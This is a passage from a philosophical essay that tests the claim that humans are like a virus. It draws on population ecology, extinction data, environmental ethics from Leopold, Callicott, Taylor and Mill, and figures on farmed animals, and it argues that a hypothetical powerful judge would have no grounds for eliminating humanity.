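Here N is the number of animals, N₀ the number at the start, t the time in years and r the growth rate. The herd doubles every 0.69/r years and goes on doubling for ever. No real population can do that, so ecologists add a carrying capacity, K, the number of animals that a place can support:

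dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), which gives N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀)e^(−rt))

This is logistic growth. While N is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As N approaches K, the term shrinks towards 0 and the population levels off. The result looks like Smith's natural equilibrium, but hunger, disease and predators can all produce the same curve without any instinct for balance.

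### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

In August 1944 the United States Coast Guard released 24 female and 5 male reindeer on St Matthew Island, 128 square miles of tundra in the Bering Sea. The Coast Guard soon abandoned its station there, and the island had no wolves. The biologist David Klein counted the reindeer over the following decades and published the results in a 1968 study. Lee (2023) reprints the study in *Note to File*.

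The table compares his counts with the two equations. The growth rate, r = 0.28, is roughly the herd's average up to 1963. The carrying capacity, K = 2,000, comes from an older estimate, cited by Klein, that this kind of land can safely support about 16 reindeer per square mile.

| Year | Exponential growth | Logistic growth | Klein's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 1957 | 1,100 | 720 | 1,350 |
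| 1963 | 5,900 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| 1966 | 13,700 | 1,750 | 42 |

The herd grew exponentially to three times the safe number, and then 99% of it died, almost certainly in the single winter of 1963–64. Klein found no fat in the marrow of the dead animals' leg bones, which showed that they had starved. He blamed a combination of causes. The herd had stripped the island of lichen, its main winter food, and too many weakened animals were competing for what remained when one of the worst winters on record buried it in snow. Only one of the known survivors was male, and he was probably unable to breed. The survivors died out over the next decade or so, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*.

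Environmental writers often use the island as a warning about overpopulation and running out of food, but *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* weakens that example. In it, Miller, Barry and Calvert argue that the winter alone would have killed the herd. Klein had reported that the number of calves per 100 cows fell from 75 to 60 between 1957 and 1963, but they trace the 75 to an unrepresentative sample and put the true ratio at about 60 in both years. They also point to a caribou population in the Canadian Arctic that fell by 83% in a single winter, although it had only three animals per hundred square kilometres.

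It doesn't support Smith's argument, though. If Miller and colleagues are right, the reindeer were still breeding nearly as fast as they could in 1963, even though the lichen was almost gone, and they showed no sign of an instinct to slow down.

Some mammals regulate their numbers better. Klein thought that roe deer and the Uganda kob, an antelope, had evolved behaviour that helps steady their numbers, and he noted that reindeer on South Georgia had apparently levelled off at about 4,000. He also cited the wolves of Isle Royale in Lake Superior as a classic case of a new population reaching a balance with its food, but a canine virus later killed most of those wolves, and inbreeding reduced them to two. In *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska*, Klein describes another failure, in which two pairs of wolves released in 1960 increased to 13 in four years,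 ate most of the deer, and dwindled to one animal by 1968.

Smith's contrast between humans and other mammals is therefore false. Where mammals live in balance with their surroundings, it is usually in large part because predators, hunger and disease limit their numbers. This doesn't excuse humans, but reindeer have also eaten their way through an island, so doing that isn't enough to make a species a virus.

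### A species whose births fall in times of plenty

The human population grew fastest in the 1960s, at about 2% a year. If it had kept growing at that rate since 1963, there would now be about 11 billion people. The actual population is about 8.3 billion, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), and the average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2.

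The United Nations' latest full projection, *World Population Prospects 2024*, has the world's population peaking at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling slightly by 2100. The UN put the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. It expects most of the growth by mid-century to come from the large number of young people already alive, who will have children even if each couple has few.

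Some demographers expect the peak much sooner. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself, which has never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. They fitted a model to 236 countries and territories and found a separate downward trend in fertility in 219 of them, with no sign of levelling off in any. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes their conjecture that fertility is falling because modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. The Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News, 2026) reports that their model projects a population peak of 9 billion in 2056.

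Population size after a peak is much less certain. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) gives a central scenario of about 4.2 billion people in 2300, but its other scenarios range from 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

Even the UN's higher peak counts against the cancer diagnosis. Hern (1999), in *How many times has the human population doubled?*, wrote that a tumour kills its host after 37 to 40 doublings, and that at the growth rates of the time the human population would reach that range within 200 to 400 years. Starting from one person, 37 doublings make about 137 billion people, while the UN's projected peak is a little over 33 doublings. Hern also wrote that cancer requires rapid, uncontrolled growth, so by his own criterion the diagnosis would no longer apply once growth stopped.

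Human population growth is also slowing in a way that no virus's does. Births have fallen while food has become more plentiful, because people have chosen smaller families or found larger ones hard to manage, whereas reindeer stop multiplying only when they starve. Most couples who stop at one child do so for practical reasons, such as the cost of housing and the loss of sleep, rather than as a sacrifice for the planet.

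Fewer people can still do more damage if each consumes more, so consumption is probably a better guide to harm than population. Hern also counted doublings of energy use, and expected the count to pass 37 early this century. Kurier quotes the demographer Frank Swiaczny as saying that the richest tenth of the world's people account for about half of resource use, and the poorer half for less than a tenth. On those figures, an average person in the richest tenth uses more than 25 times as much as an average person in the poorer half, so "humans" is too broad a term for the people who do most of the consuming.

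### What the growth has cost other species

The best evidence for V1 is what has happened to other species and their habitats. In 2019 the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, IPBES, reported that humans had significantly altered three-quarters of the Earth's land surface and destroyed more than 85% of its wetlands. It estimated that about a million species were at risk of extinction.

*The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated the total mass of each group of organisms, measured by the carbon it contains. Humans contain about 0.06 billion tonnes, livestock about 0.1 billion, and all wild mammals, including whales, about 0.007 billion. Humans and their livestock therefore outweigh wild mammals more than twentyfold. The paper also estimated that humans have reduced the mass of wild land mammals to about a seventh of its former level, and the mass of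 plants by about half. Much as a virus turns its host's cells into copies of itself, humans have turned a large part of the living world into themselves and, to an even greater extent, into cattle and pigs. The treatment of these animals is a separate part of the case against humans.

The figures for extinction are much less settled. Biologists measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years. At a rate of 1, a world with a million species would lose one species a year. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* cites estimates of 150 to 260 for the past 500 years, compared with a normal background rate of 0.1 to 1.

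In 2025 Kristen Saban and John Wiens challenged the claim that extinction is accelerating. They examined 912 recorded extinctions since about 1500, in a dataset covering almost two million species, and found that losses among plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups* (Stolte 2025) reports that most of the lost species lived on islands, where rats, pigs, goats and other animals brought by people often ate or displaced them. The main threat today is habitat destruction on the mainland, so Saban and Wiens think it is unsafe to assume that future extinctions will follow the old pattern. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban 2025), a related study of larger groups, counts 102 lost genera, mostly mammals and birds.

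Their critics object that most extinctions go unrecorded. In *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022) include probable losses among invertebrates, especially snails and other molluscs, and conclude that 150,000 to 260,000 of the roughly two million known species may have vanished since 1500. Over 500 years, that is a rate of 150 to 260 extinctions per million species per year. The 912 recorded extinctions give a rate of about 0.9 across all two million known species, which is within the normal background range. But specialists have assessed the condition of only about 163,000 species, and counting only those raises the rate to about 11. The recorded total is almost certainly too low, while the larger estimate depends on how well snails represent beetles and worms.

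The two sides also disagree about whether to call the losses a mass extinction. Wiens points out in Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?* that at least 75% of species disappeared in the five mass extinctions of the distant past. Nothing close to that has happened yet. In a letter quoted by The Spectator Australia, Cowie replied that playing down the crisis helps those who would happily let it happen. That may be true, but it isn't evidence about the extinction rate. Saban herself calls the loss of biodiversity "a huge problem right now", and Wiens attributes part of the slowdown to people working hard to save species.

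V1 is therefore about half right. Humans have displaced other life as they expanded, on a scale no other mammal has matched, but their numbers are levelling off without a famine, and some spend their careers trying to undo the damage.

### Whether the biosphere is a patient

Even if humans resembled a virus much more closely, that wouldn't show that anyone should remove them, because being a virus is never enough to make a thing worth removing. Doctors treat measles to help the child who has it, and they may deliberately give patients bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. The virologist Curtis Suttle estimated in 2007 that viruses kill about a fifth of the mass of the oceans' microbes every day, yet nobody proposes removing those viruses. People fight a virus when it harms a host for whom things can go well or badly. Anyone making the virus argument must therefore identify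 a host of this kind that humans harm.

Lovelock described the whole Earth as a living organism. He pointed out that temperature, the composition of the air and the saltiness of the sea have stayed within limits that suit life for very long periods. Philotechne's *James Lovelock, Gaia, and the Remembering of Biological Being* recounts that his collaborator Lynn Margulis objected to the word "organism" because no organism consumes its own waste. Richard Dawkins argued that natural selection could not have made the Earth regulate itself, since planets don't compete and breed.

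Lovelock answered with Daisyworld, a model planet with only black and white daisies. As its sun grows brighter, the white daisies spread and cool the planet by reflecting more light. The temperature stays steady although no daisy is trying to control it. This is a good defence of self-regulation, but it weakens the case for seeing the planet as a patient, because the steady temperature is a by-product of how the daisies grow. The philosopher Harley Cahen made a similar point about ecosystems in 1988. A traffic jam may stay the same length for an hour as cars join and leave it, but the jam doesn't benefit from staying that length.

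Residua reports that even Lovelock expected Gaia to survive the harm humans do and flourish again in due time. The species and individual animals alive now are most at risk.

A holist can give up the idea that nature is an organism and still hold that a natural whole matters for its own sake. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), the American forester Aldo Leopold proposed a land ethic that judges an act by whether it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", which includes soils, waters, plants and animals. He wanted humans to see themselves as plain members of this community instead of its conquerors.

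The philosopher J. Baird Callicott gave the idea its most severe form in *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980), which judges the worth of individual members of the biotic community by the good of the whole. He suggested that there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears, allowing for differences of size, which would leave a few million people at most. Even at its harshest, then, the land ethic would limit the number of humans rather than eliminate them.

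Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, called this kind of view "environmental fascism" in 1983 because it would allow sacrificing an individual whenever the community gained. Callicott later withdrew the severe version. He argued that people belong to several communities at once, like the rings of a tree, and that duties to the inner rings, such as family and fellow humans, usually come before duties to the land.

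This protects humans from one another, but not obviously from the imagined judge, which has no family and no loyalty to humans. The judge seems to be left with only the outer ring and the old severe rule. But Callicott, following Hume and Darwin, traced duties to feelings that creatures develop for their own communities. A judge from outside the biotic community would have no such feelings for the land either, so on his theory the land ethic gives it no reason to defend the land.

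Ecologists have also found integrity and stability hard to define. When Leopold wrote, many of them saw a forest or prairie as a tightly organised whole that returns to a stable state, but later research put more weight on fire, storms, chance arrivals of species and constant change. Callicott responded by revising the rule to condemn disturbances of an abnormal size or speed. Human activity would still often fail that test, but people can pass it by changing how they behave, without ceasing to exist.

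### Respect for each living thing

If humans resemble a virus, Paul Taylor's view implies that the patients they harm are individual organisms. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), he argued that every organism, including a plant or a microbe, is a "teleological center of life", meaning that it is organised to keep itself alive and reproduce in its own way. Things can therefore go well or badly for it, whether or not it feels anything. Taylor held that all organisms have equal inherent worth and that humans are not superior to the others. He thought the good of a population was only the combined good of its members.

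Taylor wrote in a 1981 essay that the rest of the community of life would probably greet the end of humans with a hearty "Good riddance!" That comes close to V2, but his ethics doesn't support V3, because it gives humans the same inherent worth as every other organism. Under his rules for conflicts between humans and other living things, people may defend themselves and meet their basic needs, but they must give up trivial pleasures that destroy wild creatures and must make amends for harm. A judge who followed these rules would demand a lot of humanity but could not treat human lives as worthless.

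Peter Singer objects that Taylor's talk of a plant's good is only a metaphor. Rivers and guided missiles also move reliably towards an end, but a river doesn't strive to reach the sea, and exploding isn't good for a missile. On Singer's view, only beings that can feel have interests that matter morally. Other critics think that nobody could live by Taylor's claim that all living things have equal worth. If a carrot and a child have the same worth, it is hard to explain why someone may cook the carrot to feed the child, and Taylor's rules seem to favour humans more often than equal worth would allow.

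Singer's objection is strong against plants and microbes, and I know of no good reply to it there. But it doesn't apply to animals that can suffer. A trapped fox or a seabird covered in oil is a full moral patient, and Taylor, Singer and Regan agree that it counts morally.

### The argument from harm

An opponent of humanity can therefore give up the virus and keep a simpler argument:

- H1. Many animals are moral patients.
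- H2. Humans harm them gravely and on an enormous scale, and could avoid much of it.
- H3. Such harm makes the world worse, to that extent, than it would be without it.
- Conclusion: in this respect, the world is worse with humans behaving as they do.

This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether reindeer control their numbers, whether the Earth is alive, or whether extinctions peaked in 1925. It would still apply to a stable population of one billion people who went on harming animals as gravely. Someone who thinks species or ecosystems matter for their own sake can add them to H1, but the argument works without them.

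Its conclusion is also more limited than V2, because it leaves out what would be lost with humans, who may be the only beings able to value a forest as a forest.

Humans can stop doing a particular harm and go on living, so the argument from harm also allows a remedy short of eliminating them. Calling humans a virus obscures this, because a virus such as measles can't choose to stop infecting people, and doctors have to stop the virus itself. Whalers, for example, had reduced the humpback whales of the western South Atlantic to a few hundred by the 1950s. Governments banned the hunting, and there are now about 25,000.

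## Whether human activity is a natural process

Humans accused of spreading at the expense of other species can reply that their behaviour is natural. They evolved like every other species, and they use evolved abilities to build, spread and compete. On this defence, a city is as natural as a beaver dam, and the extinctions humans cause are as natural as those of the distant past. If this defence succeeds, V2 loses its support, because there are no grounds left for blaming humans.

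This is an appeal to nature, the inference that something is good, or at least blameless, because it is natural. The virus argument often relies on the reverse inference, that humans are bad for the world because they are intruders in nature. Philosophers usually regard both inferences as fallacies.

### Mill's two senses of "nature"

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic explanation of what is wrong with them in his essay *On Nature*, published in 1874, the year after his death. He distinguished two main meanings of the word "nature." In the broad sense, nature is everything that happens, along with its causes. In the narrow sense, it is only what happens without human intervention.

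A steam engine is natural in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. Mill pointed out that a ship floats by the same laws as a tree that the wind has uprooted and blown into the water. People only ever move things to where other forces take over, and Mill counted the human will among the powers of nature too.

Mill argued that the advice to follow nature, in the broad sense of the word, is empty because nobody can do anything else. A person who eats dinner and a person who swallows poison both act within the laws of nature. Mill thought people confused this advice with the sensible advice to study nature. Someone who walks into a gunpowder store without thinking about explosions, and dies in one, has still obeyed every law of nature. Knowing those laws is more useful, but it helps people do harm as much as it helps them do good.

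The defence of humanity has the same weakness. If "human activity is natural" means only that humans break no physical laws, the claim is true, but murder and surgery break no physical laws either.

In the narrow sense, Mill thought the advice was both irrational and immoral. It is irrational because people act in order to change how things would otherwise go. Anyone who followed the advice could not plough a field, wear clothes or put up an umbrella. It is immoral because nature kills every living thing, often slowly and painfully, and Mill observed that most of the crimes for which people go to prison are "nature's every-day performances". If we were justified in doing whatever nature does, we would be justified in torture. Someone who admires a wolf's care for her pups but not how she feeds them is judging nature by some other standard.

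Mill also rejected naturalness as an excuse, since almost every bad act comes from natural feelings. He thought people accept the excuse because they can imagine giving in to the same temptation. That helps explain why the excuse appeals to humans, many of whom would also clear a forest to feed their families. A judge that had never felt hungry or wanted a bigger house would not sympathize in this way.

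### Watson, Callicott and the beavers

The dispute revived in the twentieth century among philosophers who wanted to protect the environment. Some of them, including the Norwegian Arne Naess, founded deep ecology, a movement that rejects human-centred ethics and holds that other living things have value of their own. In *A Critique of Anti-Anthropocentric Biocentrism* (1983), the American philosopher Richard Watson accused them of contradicting themselves by calling humans one species among others and then setting them apart as the one species that should not interfere with nature. Watson argued that an ethic that really treated species as equals would restrict humans no more than any other animal.

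Anderson (2020), in *The Self in Deep Ecology*, quotes the most provocative part of Watson's article, where he wrote that humans cause extinctions and change the Earth's ecology because that is what humans do, and that the species should be free to live out its evolutionary potential, even if it destroys itself. "It is nature's way," he added. Watson thought this followed from his opponents' premises, but he didn't want humanity to destroy itself. He concluded that the best argument for protecting the environment is that humans want to survive.

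Watson is right that nobody can consistently call humans just another species and also place them outside nature. But equality between species doesn't imply equal restrictions. Lions, like babies, are moral patients but not moral agents, so they have no duties. Asking more of humans recognises their moral agency without giving their interests extra weight. Watson also describes people who hold back as "curbing their natural behavior", but if everything humans do is natural, creating a nature reserve is as natural as bulldozing one. Appealing to "nature's way" therefore gives no reason to prefer either.

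Anderson instead defends deep ecology with the Buddhist teaching that there is no separate, permanent self. A person who sees no firm boundary between themselves and a river can protect the river without setting humans apart from it. This view removes the contradiction, but it is much more controversial than the observation that lions can't understand duties.

In the best-known comparison of humans with beavers, J. Baird Callicott wrote that if humans are an evolved species like any other, their works are "as natural as those of beavers, or termites". Moriarty's *Nature Naturalized* quotes and criticizes this passage. Callicott thought that the view of human works as unnatural survived from before Darwin, when people believed that God had made humans in his image or that reason raised them above all other animals.

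He was criticizing the American idea of wilderness as land where people may visit but not live. Callicott (2000), in *Contemporary Criticisms of the Received Wilderness Idea*, describes what this idea has done to people who already lived in such places. In India's Nagarhole National Park, for example, about 6,000 forest dwellers lived alongside about forty tigers. The state forest department wanted the people out, although it had invited a hotel chain to build inside the park.

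The virus argument extends the same idea to the whole planet. In *The Trouble with Wilderness*, the historian William Cronon (1995) wrote that if nature dies wherever humans enter it, people can save it only by killing themselves. He thought this conclusion absurd and blamed it on the sharp division between humans and nature.

But Callicott, the philosopher best known for the comparison with beavers, accepted that human activity is natural without concluding that humans may do as they like. In the same essay he says that people now alive are causing the sixth mass extinction in the Earth's history, and he calls for reserves for species that don't live well alongside humans. Elsewhere he described the changes made by industrial civilisation as "albeit natural, not normal", because they are so fast and radical.

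### What separates a city from a beaver dam

Other philosophers think the difference between natural and made things is real and matters. Robert Elliot took "natural" to mean something like "unmodified by human activity". He accepted that humans evolved, but thought their power to reason had taken them beyond nature. Eric Katz thought the difference was purpose. A reservoir exists because somebody wanted to store water, while nobody intended the lake that forms behind a landslide.

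Elliot's best-known argument compares a restored landscape with a forged painting. Suppose a mining company digs up some dunes and then rebuilds them so well that no visitor can tell. He thought something valuable would still be lost, because people value wild dunes partly for how they formed, just as they value a Vermeer partly because Vermeer painted it.

Steven Vogel objected that human minds are also products of evolution, so anyone who says that planning makes a thing unnatural is assuming that planning is unnatural, which is the point in dispute. In *Does the Idea of Wilderness Need a Defence?* (2008), Keeling presents this objection alongside the views of Elliot and Katz. In *Thinking Like a Mall* (2015), Vogel proposed that environmental philosophers stop using the concept of nature, because in the broad sense nothing people do could harm nature, and in the narrow sense hardly any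 of it is left to protect. He would rather ask what kind of environment people should make and live in.

Purpose is also an awkward way to separate the artificial from the natural, because animals seem to have purposes. The philosopher Charles Taliaferro (2010) raised this difficulty when someone asked him why a log cabin is more artificial than a beaver's lodge. Rolston has an answer in *Technology versus Nature*. Beavers may intend to build a dam, but they don't draw up plans, calculate how much electricity it could produce, or refuse a building permit until the design includes a ladder for salmon. He says that if they did, "they would not be beavers any more".

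Rolston argues that humans are distinct because they have a culture that they can teach, criticize and add to over many generations. He compares a wild goose with a Boeing 777, an airliner with three million parts. Both fly by the laws of aerodynamics, but the goose inherits its wings and most of its skill, while the airliner depends on centuries of accumulated learning. In *The wilderness idea reaffirmed*, Rolston called Callicott's view that humans are entirely natural "a metaphysical confusion".

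Moriarty draws the line in a similar place and defines culture as information that passes between generations by some means other than genes. This definition does not mention souls, so someone who believes in nothing supernatural can still distinguish nature from culture. Darwin did so when he contrasted natural selection with artificial selection by breeders. Moriarty accepts that other animals have some culture and treats naturalness as a matter of degree. A dairy cow is less natural than a bison, because people have bred it for milk, but more natural than a vacuum cleaner.

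On a scale of naturalness, a city ranks far below a beaver dam. But being more natural doesn't make something better, since smallpox is more natural than the vaccine against it.

Rolston (1979), in *Can and ought we to follow nature?*, shows what a defender of human destructiveness would have to prove. He agreed with Mill that everybody follows nature in the broad sense. He added that nobody can follow it if all deliberate conduct counts as unnatural. Between these extremes he distinguished four ways in which people might follow nature more or less closely:

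| Way of following nature | What it involves | Rolston's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic | Using natural laws to keep our surroundings stable and ourselves well | Possible, but not a moral matter |
| Imitative | Taking nature as a model for how to treat other people | Impossible, because nature is amoral or even immoral |
| Axiological | Regarding nature as something of value | Possible, and we ought to |
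| Tutorial | Letting nature teach us our place in the larger system | Possible, and we ought to |

The defence that other species also destroy their rivals depends on the imitative way of following nature, the one Rolston rejects. The two ways he recommends would lead people to treat other species more carefully.

Keeling thinks that much of this dispute is about words. A biologist who says that humans are part of nature and a hiker who goes to the mountains to get back to nature both use the word correctly. Someone who points at the Golden Gate Bridge and praises the beauty of nature misuses the word, even if they know that people built the bridge. Keeling adds that even Callicott needs the ordinary contrast between humans and nature, because he writes of changes that industry imposes "upon nature" while calling those changes natural.

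Keeling seems to be right about this. Callicott and Rolston both accept that humans evolved and that engineers design airliners, so even if they agreed on terms, they could still disagree about how much wild land to protect.

### The bacteria that changed the air

Rolston mentions that photosynthesis altered the oxygen content of the atmosphere, alongside beaver dams and burrows, as an example of how other species remake their surroundings. It is the hardest example for anyone who thinks that only humans wreck a planet. The organisms responsible were cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to make sugar from carbon dioxide and water and release oxygen as waste:

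6CO₂ + 6H₂O → C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6O₂

For a long time this had little effect on the air. Volcanic gases and dissolved iron in the sea reacted with the oxygen and removed it. Decay also reverses the equation, so a rotting microbe uses up about as much oxygen as it released while growing. Oxygen could therefore build up only if mud buried some dead microbes before they decayed, and if this left oxygen over faster than the iron and gases could remove it. Oxygen began to build up about 2.4 billion years ago.

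Oxygen reacts readily with the molecules in living cells, and most life at the time had no defences against it. The rise in oxygen probably killed a great many organisms and confined others to airless places such as deep mud, where their descendants still live. It may also have helped start a severe ice age by destroying methane, which had kept the planet warm. Nobody knows how many kinds of microbe disappeared, because microbes leave few identifiable fossils.

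No one condemns cyanobacteria for changing the planet. If humans are also a product of evolution doing the same, condemning them requires some other reason.

Speed is one possible answer, but it affects how much harm a change does, not whether anyone is to blame for it. Estimates of how long the main rise in oxygen took range from about a million years to more than a hundred million. Even a million years is 2,000 times as long as the five centuries in which biologists have recorded extinctions caused by humans. Speed matters to the victims because populations can sometimes adapt to slow change, as many microbes did to oxygen. But a poisoner who takes ten years to kill someone is still a murderer, and nobody blames the asteroid that struck the Earth 66 million years ago, though it did most of its damage far faster than humans have.

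The victims were also different. Microbes almost certainly feel nothing, so the oxygen harmed no moral patients unless Paul Taylor was right that every organism counts morally. Humans have destroyed the homes of animals that can suffer, which makes the human case worse. But a volcano can also burn a forest full of monkeys, and, like the asteroid, it is not guilty of anything.

Mill argued that a good outcome does not excuse the act that caused it. People in his day believed that the Great Fire of London had made the city healthier. He pointed out that it would have done so just as well if arsonists had started it, and they would still have been criminals. The same reasoning answers someone who says that the present extinctions may make way for something remarkable, as the oxygen did for large animals, which could not have evolved without it.

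Foresight comes closer to explaining the difference. Cyanobacteria couldn't anticipate anything, but an ecologist can often say which species a new road will endanger. Callicott reports that about thirty genera of large animals vanished from the Americas around the time human hunters arrived, and that the hunters were very probably the cause. But a band of people following mammoths could hardly have known that mammoths were disappearing across a whole continent, so they deserve much less blame than a modern company that knowingly builds on the last habitat of a species.

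To be responsible for a harm, a person must be able to do something about it as well as foresee it. An astronomer who sees an asteroid coming but can't stop it is not responsible for the impact. A cyanobacterium that stopped splitting water would have lost its main source of energy, but humans have given up harmful practices and prospered. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life on land from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit these gases and later banned nearly all uses of them. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

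Unlike what bacteria do, what people do depends partly on what they learn and which reasons they accept. A warning in a scientific journal can change what a government does, for example. This difference remains even if the human will is one more power of nature, as in Mill's broad sense, and human learning and reasoning have causes. Perhaps those causes left people no more able to stop than the bacteria were, and some philosophers think that real responsibility requires more than the ability to respond to reasons. If they are right, nobody is to blame for the extinctions, but nobody is to blame for murder either, so being natural gives humans no special excuse.

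Hardly anyone can stop an extinction alone. A fisher who stays in harbour saves few fish if all the other boats go out. The ability to stop belongs mostly to governments, companies and other groups that can make rules and keep to them, and to the people with the most influence over those groups. Most of the blame should therefore fall on them, and very little on a subsistence farmer or a child.

### What this changes in the two arguments

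If humans are as natural as beavers, the virus argument can no longer rest on the claim that they are intruders. The argument from harm still applies, because it doesn't depend on whether humans are natural. For example, a pig in a crate too small to turn round in suffers just as much whether or not the crate counts as natural.

Being natural would not protect humans either. If everything that evolution produces is natural, then so is a new disease that kills everyone, and if everything that humans make is natural too, then so is a machine that kills everyone. Anyone who defends extinctions to a more powerful agent as natural has no grounds to object if the agent applies the same reasoning to humans. Naturalness also does not support the kindness argument, because cruelty and indifference are as natural as kindness.

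If Elliot and Katz are instead right that human works are not natural, a defender of the virus argument must still show that this is bad, and it plainly isn't for wells, spectacles and anaesthetics. Elliot can say that some value disappears whenever people remake a wild place. That is a good reason to leave more places alone, but this value is one among many, and it would have to outweigh eight billion human lives to support the virus argument.

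Eliminating humans might not restore nature's lost value. Katz says that restored areas "will never be natural", because somebody designed them. An Earth that a powerful agent had deliberately cleared of people would also be designed, at least if the purposes of nonhuman agents count.

Something like this has already happened by accident. Callicott, following the geographer William Denevan, reports that diseases from Europe and Africa killed up to 90% of the people of the Americas, often before any settlers reached them. The settlers mistook the depopulated land for untouched wilderness, although it looked wild partly because so many people had died. Nobody thinks the wilder landscape made those deaths good.

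Whether humans are natural matters much less than their ability to foresee the effects of their actions and choose differently. This ability makes them responsible in a way that no virus is, and some philosophers think it is part of what makes human beings valuable. The imagined judge has the same ability, so it couldn't excuse killing humanity by saying that species have always died out.

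## The record of human harm to animals

The argument from harm depends on its second premise, H2, that humans harm animals gravely and on an enormous scale, and could avoid much of this harm. Hunting, the fur trade and laboratory experiments contribute, but the food industry kills by far the most animals.

### How many animals die for food

Governments tell the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a United Nations agency, how many farm animals are slaughtered in their countries. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) adds up these reports to get a total of 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, or about 11 for every person alive. Most of them are chickens. Ducks come second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cattle combined.

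The true number of animals killed is higher than the FAO's total. For some species, only a few countries report figures, and according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*, the total also leaves out the male chicks killed in the egg industry. Hatcheries kill these chicks soon after they hatch because they will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat.

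Fish are harder to count because the FAO records them by weight, so researchers estimate their number by dividing the total weight by the average weight of one fish. In *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) looked up typical slaughter weights for 91 species and used related species where data were missing. They estimated that the 56 million tonnes of fish farmed in 2019 contained about 124 billion fish, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. The middle figure implies an average weight of about 450 grams, whereas an average of 330 grams would give about 170 billion fish.

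Mood publishes these estimates through the Fishcount project, which has since updated them to 2022 and added crustaceans such as shrimps. The table lists the main figures.

| Animals killed each year | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals (2024) | 87.9 billion | Governments count individual animals |
| Farmed fish (2022) | 133 billion (86–181 billion) | Weight produced ÷ average weight |
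| Farmed crustaceans (2022) | 630 billion (310–950 billion) | Weight produced ÷ average weight |
| Wild fish (yearly average, 2000–2019) | 1,100–2,200 billion | Weight landed ÷ average weight |

Even the lowest figures add up to more than 1.5 trillion animals a year. The estimate for wild fish leaves out illegal catches and fish that crews throw back dead. More than half of the wild fish caught in 2010, by number, went into fishmeal and oil, much of which feeds farmed fish.

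How much of this counts as harm depends on which animals can suffer. Mood and colleagues cite evidence that fish detect painful stimuli and seem to feel bad afterwards. Some biologists disagree, because fish lack the cortex that human pain seems to require. There is less evidence that shrimps suffer. Excluding both fish and shrimps still leaves about 88 billion animals, over 90% of them birds.

### How farmed animals live

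The term "factory farm" has no agreed definition. Researchers in the United States usually rely on official categories, which depend on how many animals a farm confines and for how long. A medium-sized chicken operation, for example, has between 37,500 and 124,999 birds. The categories ignore how much space each bird has, although this matters a great deal for its welfare.

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, applied these categories to the national farm census. It estimated that 99% of farmed animals in the United States were on factory farms in 2022, according to Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023, since updated). The share was lowest for cattle, about 75% of which spent at least 45 days a year in confined feeding operations.

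The worldwide figure is much less reliable. Anthis and Anthis (2019), in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, put the share at 74% of farmed land animals, but they warn that they relied heavily on another institute's numbers without knowing clearly how it reached them. It is still safe to say that most farmed land animals live this way.

Some painful practices are routine. Dairy farmers typically take calves from their mothers shortly after birth, which distresses both. Farms also castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic, according to Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered*. Most chickens go to slaughter before they are two months old, though they could live for years. Most farmed fish suffocate in air or ice slurry without being stunned first. Mood and colleagues found that at least 70% of farmed fish had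 no legal protection at slaughter.

People could avoid much of this. Researchers have published machine settings for stunning the species that make up at least a fifth of farmed fish. Most people in rich countries could also eat well without meat, although a herder on dry grassland may have few other sources of food. H2 therefore seems well supported, at least for birds and mammals.

### Cooper's verdict on character

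There are two main ways to judge humanity from this record. One, taken by the British philosopher David E. Cooper, is to look at what it reveals about human character. In *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018), he argues that honest reflection on how people treat animals leads to a dark judgment of humankind. According to Kidd's review of the book, *Animals, Misanthropy, and Humanity*, Cooper groups human failings into five clusters, associated with hatred, greed, vanity, mindlessness and bad faith.

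A single practice can involve several of these failings. A company that crowds hens into cages to save money is greedy, and a shopper who buys the cheapest chicken and pretends that the bird lived well is in bad faith. Kidd gives the example of people crushing wasps as casually as they brush away crumbs. Cooper thinks people's treatment of animals is worse because it is so casual and because many of their reasons for it are trivial.

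Cooper thinks that once we see that keeping a hen in a battery cage is cruel, we know what is wrong with it without adding up pleasures and pains, and a theory of the hen's rights would contribute nothing. He also distrusts writers who complain that it is illogical to love dogs and eat pigs. He thinks this criticism is too mild, because people would much rather admit to being inconsistent than to being callous.

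Cooper's verdict is therefore less sensitive to errors in the statistics. Even if the true number of farmed fish were half the estimate, the people who let them suffocate would be no kinder. But he needs to show that the failings are widespread, since a few cruel farmers would not justify a judgment about a whole species.

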